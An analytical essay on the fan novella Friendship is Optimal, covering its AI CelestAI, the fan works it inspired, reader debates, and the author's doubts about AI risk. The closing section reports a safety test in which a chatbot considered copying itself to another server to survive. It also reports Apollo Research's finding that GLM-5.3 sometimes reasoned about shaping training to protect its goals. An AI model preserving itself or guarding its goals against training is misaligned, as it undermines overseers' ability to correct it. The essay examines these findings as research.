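CelestAI values a created pony as much as a human, so a victim who hated the abuse would presumably count heavily against allowing it. Making the victim enjoy the abuse removes that objection. A defender could argue that the pony likes her life and would otherwise never have existed, so it is hard to say anyone has harmed her. Most people will still think something has gone badly wrong. One reason is that the consent rule doesn't protect her when she most needs it, at her creation. CelestAI would need permission to change an existing person into someone who enjoys abuse, but it can create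 such a person without permission because she doesn't yet exist to give or refuse it.

CelestAI can also use created minds to persuade people. When it wants Hanna's help with Greg, it creates a modified version of her to avoid lying to him through a puppet version. The new Hanna could presumably mean everything she tells him, which would make her both more honest and more convincing than a puppet.

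In *Always Say No*, CelestAI also brings back several dead people, at least partially, probably by combining what it has learned about them with the memories of people who knew them. TV Tropes leaves open whether CelestAI is telling the survivors a comforting lie or whether they choose to believe it.

Survival is much more doubtful here than in Síofra's case, because CelestAI had her brain to copy. Other people may remember what a dead man said and did, but they know very little of what he kept to himself. Many different minds would fit those memories. CelestAI has to fill the gaps, and its drive gives it a reason to pick the version that will please the mourners most. The dead man can't consent to this or object that CelestAI has got him wrong.

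Amy is a strange case because she doesn't please Ryan for long. Some readers concluded that she was different from the woman he had been mourning. If CelestAI rebuilt her accurately, it must have had something better to work from than his memories. If it didn't, it may have created a woman whom Ryan would want back and then outgrow. Either way, it brought her into Equestria at least partly to get Ryan there. But she ends up with her own friends and work she loves, and nothing in the last chapter suggests that she wishes CelestAI had left her dead.

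### The case for CelestAI

Lydia was dying when Greg found her, and in Equestria she can expect perfect health for as long as she wants it. Uploaded people can still be unhappy, but their physical suffering never exceeds fairly minor pain. After hundreds of millions of years, hardly anyone in the novella is tired of living, partly because CelestAI can remove boredom on request. CelestAI also stopped most of a nuclear war. Skyros, replying to readers, called it "very-nearly-but-not-quite omnibenevolent", which seems fair judging only by how the uploaded humans are doing.

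But Lydia was in danger from wild dogs because civilisation had collapsed, and it had collapsed because CelestAI persuaded almost everyone to leave. Uploading was certainly better for her than dying in the ruins, but that doesn't show she was better off than she would have been if CelestAI had left her world alone.

CelestAI's defenders reply that someone would have built an AI anyway. Other people in the setting are building them, and the one that nearly released the smile plague would have treated Lydia far worse. The Eldraeverse blogger points to these rival projects when explaining why humanity got so lucky. If the alternative was the plague, a few dishonest upload deals are a minor harm by comparison.

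I find this a good argument for stopping the rivals, and perhaps for building CelestAI in the first place.

It even gives CelestAI some excuse for manipulating programmers like Ryan, who could help somebody build another AI. It does much less to excuse CelestAI for blowing up Greg, who was one of the last 55,000 people on a ruined planet, had no interest in building an AI, and was busy helping CelestAI's own customers. Blowing him up protected nobody from a plague. CelestAI did it because he would be more satisfied as a pony, and its drive doesn't let it accept less satisfaction.

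Hanna wrote the rules and knew the alternatives, but her judgment of whether the bargain was worth it may be unreliable. By the end of the novella she is Princess Luna, and one of the things she values most is not having made a terrible mistake. TV Tropes notes that CelestAI can satisfy this value. It could show her that she chose well or, if she didn't, tell her a comforting lie about the world outside.

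## How large did the Optimalverse grow, and how was it judged?

Readers have argued about Hanna's bargain since 2012, and Iceman made it easy for them to argue in fiction. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* page, Iceman gave other people permission to write in the setting and created a FIMFiction group for their stories.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable, dated count of the group's members or stories. TV Tropes has separate pages for five derivative works, including *Let's Play: Equestria Online!* and *The Horizonverse*. A 2021 anthology contains fifteen pieces, and its editor named four novels that were too long to include. That makes nineteen titles, presumably including the novella itself, and the editor had more stories to choose from.

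Optimalverse stories must be a small part of FIMFiction, whatever their true number. The site had more than 150,000 stories by September 2025, so even a thousand of these would be less than 1% of the total.

FIMFiction kept growing after the cartoon ended in 2019, but it has become harder to join. It closed registration in June 2025 because of spam accounts, and by February 2026 newcomers had to ask the staff on Discord for an account. That probably makes it harder for the Optimalverse group to recruit new readers of the novella.

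### Two books in 2021

The clearest signs of activity come from 2021, when fans produced two printed collections within a few months. The first came out of a writing contest called Optimized World. *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021) announced the second, and a commenter there called it an "awesome accompaniment" to the first.

The new book was *Badge Granted*, which Ponyfeather, a small press for pony fan fiction, released on 24 November 2021. The press's editor had been intrigued by Iceman's novella since 2012 or 2013. But Ponyfeather doesn't print anything under 50,000 words, and the novella has fewer than 39,000, so the editor decided to fill out the volume with the "most important" stories set in the Optimalverse and asked Iceman and the FIMFiction group which to include.

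Almost all the stories people suggested were novels, including Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens*, Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*, and two by pjabrony, *Spiraling Upwards* and *All the President's Horses*. Ponyfeather didn't have time to print a whole series. The editor and Iceman could have filled one book with a few long stories, but they preferred to represent more writers, even though the editor worried that a book meant to please everybody might please nobody.

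The final collection has fifteen works by fifteen authors, about 250,000 words on more than 700 pages. Iceman wrote a preface about the novella and watching the setting grow over the decade. Some contributors were included because they had done a lot for the Optimalverse, even though their best-known stories didn't fit. One of the works is a two-page poem.

The contents of *Badge Granted* are therefore a poor guide to what fans liked best. The editor had originally asked which stories mattered most to the setting's lore, which isn't quite a question about quality. Fans might call a story important because other writers borrowed its rules, even if they didn't especially enjoy it.

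The book took two years to make, partly because of its unusual formatting. Ponyfeather normally uses an old-fashioned typeface to match the look of the cartoon, but the editor thought this was wrong for stories set inside a computer. One story has pages of chatroom dialogue, which needed its own layout. Others have pop-up messages announcing that a character has earned a badge, which gave the book its title.

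Calling 2021 a revival slightly overstates it, since the first invitations went out in November 2019. The two books probably came out close together by chance. Still, fifteen authors contributed to a collection that appeared nine years after the novella. One reader responded to the announcement with "This satisfies my values."

### Utopia or horror?

In the review *MLP*, Gwern Branwen claims that readers split almost evenly over whether the novella describes a utopia or a dystopia. Branwen gives no poll or count, so this is best taken as the impression of someone who followed the discussions. Branwen also quotes, as typical, a reader who thought living in the novella's world would be hell but still "better than our world today".

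It is hard to say which side that reader is on, because someone could find Equestria hellish and still emigrate if they thought Earth was worse.

A similar comparison appears in the LessWrong comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Branwen's short story about an AI takeover. Iceman starts one discussion by announcing, with mock solemnity, that CelestAI is more likely to exist than a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, partly because the internet has more text about ponies than about paperclips. The joke seems to be that future AIs will learn from this comment too. Iceman directs any reader who can't process videos yet to the cartoon's transcripts.

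One person answers seriously that CelestAI would be a "relatively good outcome" that they could live with, and doubts that the most likely outcome is as good. They are comparing CelestAI with other AIs that people might build, whereas Branwen's reader was comparing Equestria with the present day. Neither calls it a good future.

Another comment in the thread makes the setting more attractive by letting people who don't want to spend eternity as ponies stay human, so "Friendship is optional." This contradicts the novella, but a sympathetic reader would naturally want it. CelestAI still satisfies people's values, without the condition that most people would find ridiculous, but it also still takes aliens apart for their atoms.

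Other readers think the novella is meant to be horrifying. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page for subjective reactions, complains that some people had to be told the novella is cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. Cosmic horror is usually about people facing something vast that doesn't share their concerns. The wiki's main page on the novella lists the ending under "Downer Ending" but also describes the uploaded ponies as living in a virtual utopia.

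Iceman meant the novella partly as a warning, but that doesn't settle whether life in Equestria would be bad, because a warning can describe a place where the residents are very happy. Readers who call Equestria a utopia are mostly thinking about those residents, while readers who call it a horror can point to everyone else, including whole civilisations that CelestAI destroys to make room. The Eldraeverse post also finds horror inside Equestria, in the minds CelestAI creates to satisfy somebody else's values.

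The ponies probably affect people's reactions as well. In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter suspected that readers who didn't like the cartoon would miss most of what made such a future inspiring or fun. Another thought the strangeness was useful because most readers would see that somebody else's wish was coming true. Those readers would presumably notice the arrangement's flaws more easily, but they might also underrate how much an emigrant like David enjoys it.

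These judgments are all about the novella and may not apply to the other stories. The delighted early comments on Chatoyance's *Caelum Est Conterrens* were about its first chapter. Branwen mentions *Caelum* as a follow-up, but the even split is about the novella. *Caelum* could easily have divided people differently, because it stays close to one emigrant who is happy with her choice.

### Iceman's doubts

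CelestAI predicts the result of each action it could take, judges how well each result would satisfy people's values, and chooses the best. In November 2023, Iceman argued in a post called *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* that language models contain nothing that does this, and that fears based on this picture of AI were mistaken.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it a little at a time to improve its predictions. Further training makes it more useful, but no one ever writes a goal into it the way Hanna did with CelestAI. If Iceman is right, programmers have no sentence like "satisfy values through friendship and ponies" to get slightly wrong.

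Iceman makes related arguments in the LessWrong comments gathered in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, many of them about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote much of the early material on LessWrong. By Iceman's account, MIRI expected AIs to have explicit goals and quickly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. It spent a decade on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. Iceman thinks this work is irrelevant if AI comes from deep learning, the method behind language models. To Iceman, deep learning systems didn't seem likely to improve themselves that suddenly, or to behave well only until they were strong enough not to.

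One person replied that Iceman had "updated incorrectly" by forgetting when these things were supposed to happen. Nobody should have expected runaway self-improvement before AI could develop its own software without a skilled programmer working closely with it, and at that time it couldn't. So Iceman could learn very little from the lack of a runaway AI. AI has since come much closer to being able to develop its own software without that help.

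Iceman also thinks people shouldn't believe in a danger until they have an example of it, because otherwise they have probably fixed on one possibility out of many without good reason. Computer security has a rude saying that amounts to "show us a working example or go away". For example, people took the processor flaw Meltdown seriously because the researchers who announced it had a program that used it to read passwords from a password manager.

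LessWrong user lc objected that having no working example doesn't show that a system is safe. Another user, niplav, pointed out that cryptographers were already worrying about quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was factoring the number 15. The cryptographers were right not to wait for a quantum computer that could break real codes, since replacing those codes takes years.

Anthropic's researchers looked inside one of its models as it wrote rhyming verse and found that it chose a rhyme before writing the words leading up to it. They had expected to show that it didn't plan ahead. Planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning to take over the world, but the finding does suggest that training a model on text can produce some planning without anyone building it in.

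Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds a chatbot safety test less impressive than Geoffrey Hinton made it sound. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, described the test and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But the testers had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered, and had spelled out how it might copy itself to another server.

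Hinton defended his conclusion by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will realise it has to survive to achieve whatever goals people give it. CelestAI reasons similarly when it destroys rival AIs. Hinton's argument may well hold for an agent with a strong enough goal, but the test supplied the goal, so it can't show that language models have a goal of their own.

The safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasoned without being prompted about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

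This is uncomfortably close to what Iceman said language models lacked, because GLM-5.3 was considering how its actions would affect a goal. Most models in 2023 reasoned much less before answering, so Iceman may have been roughly right about them, but the argument is no longer a good reason to dismiss the fear.

GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and the goals it seemed to protect were ones it attributed to its developers. Apollo's finding doesn't show that a single fixed goal governs everything the model does, or that it compares plans nearly as thoroughly as CelestAI does.
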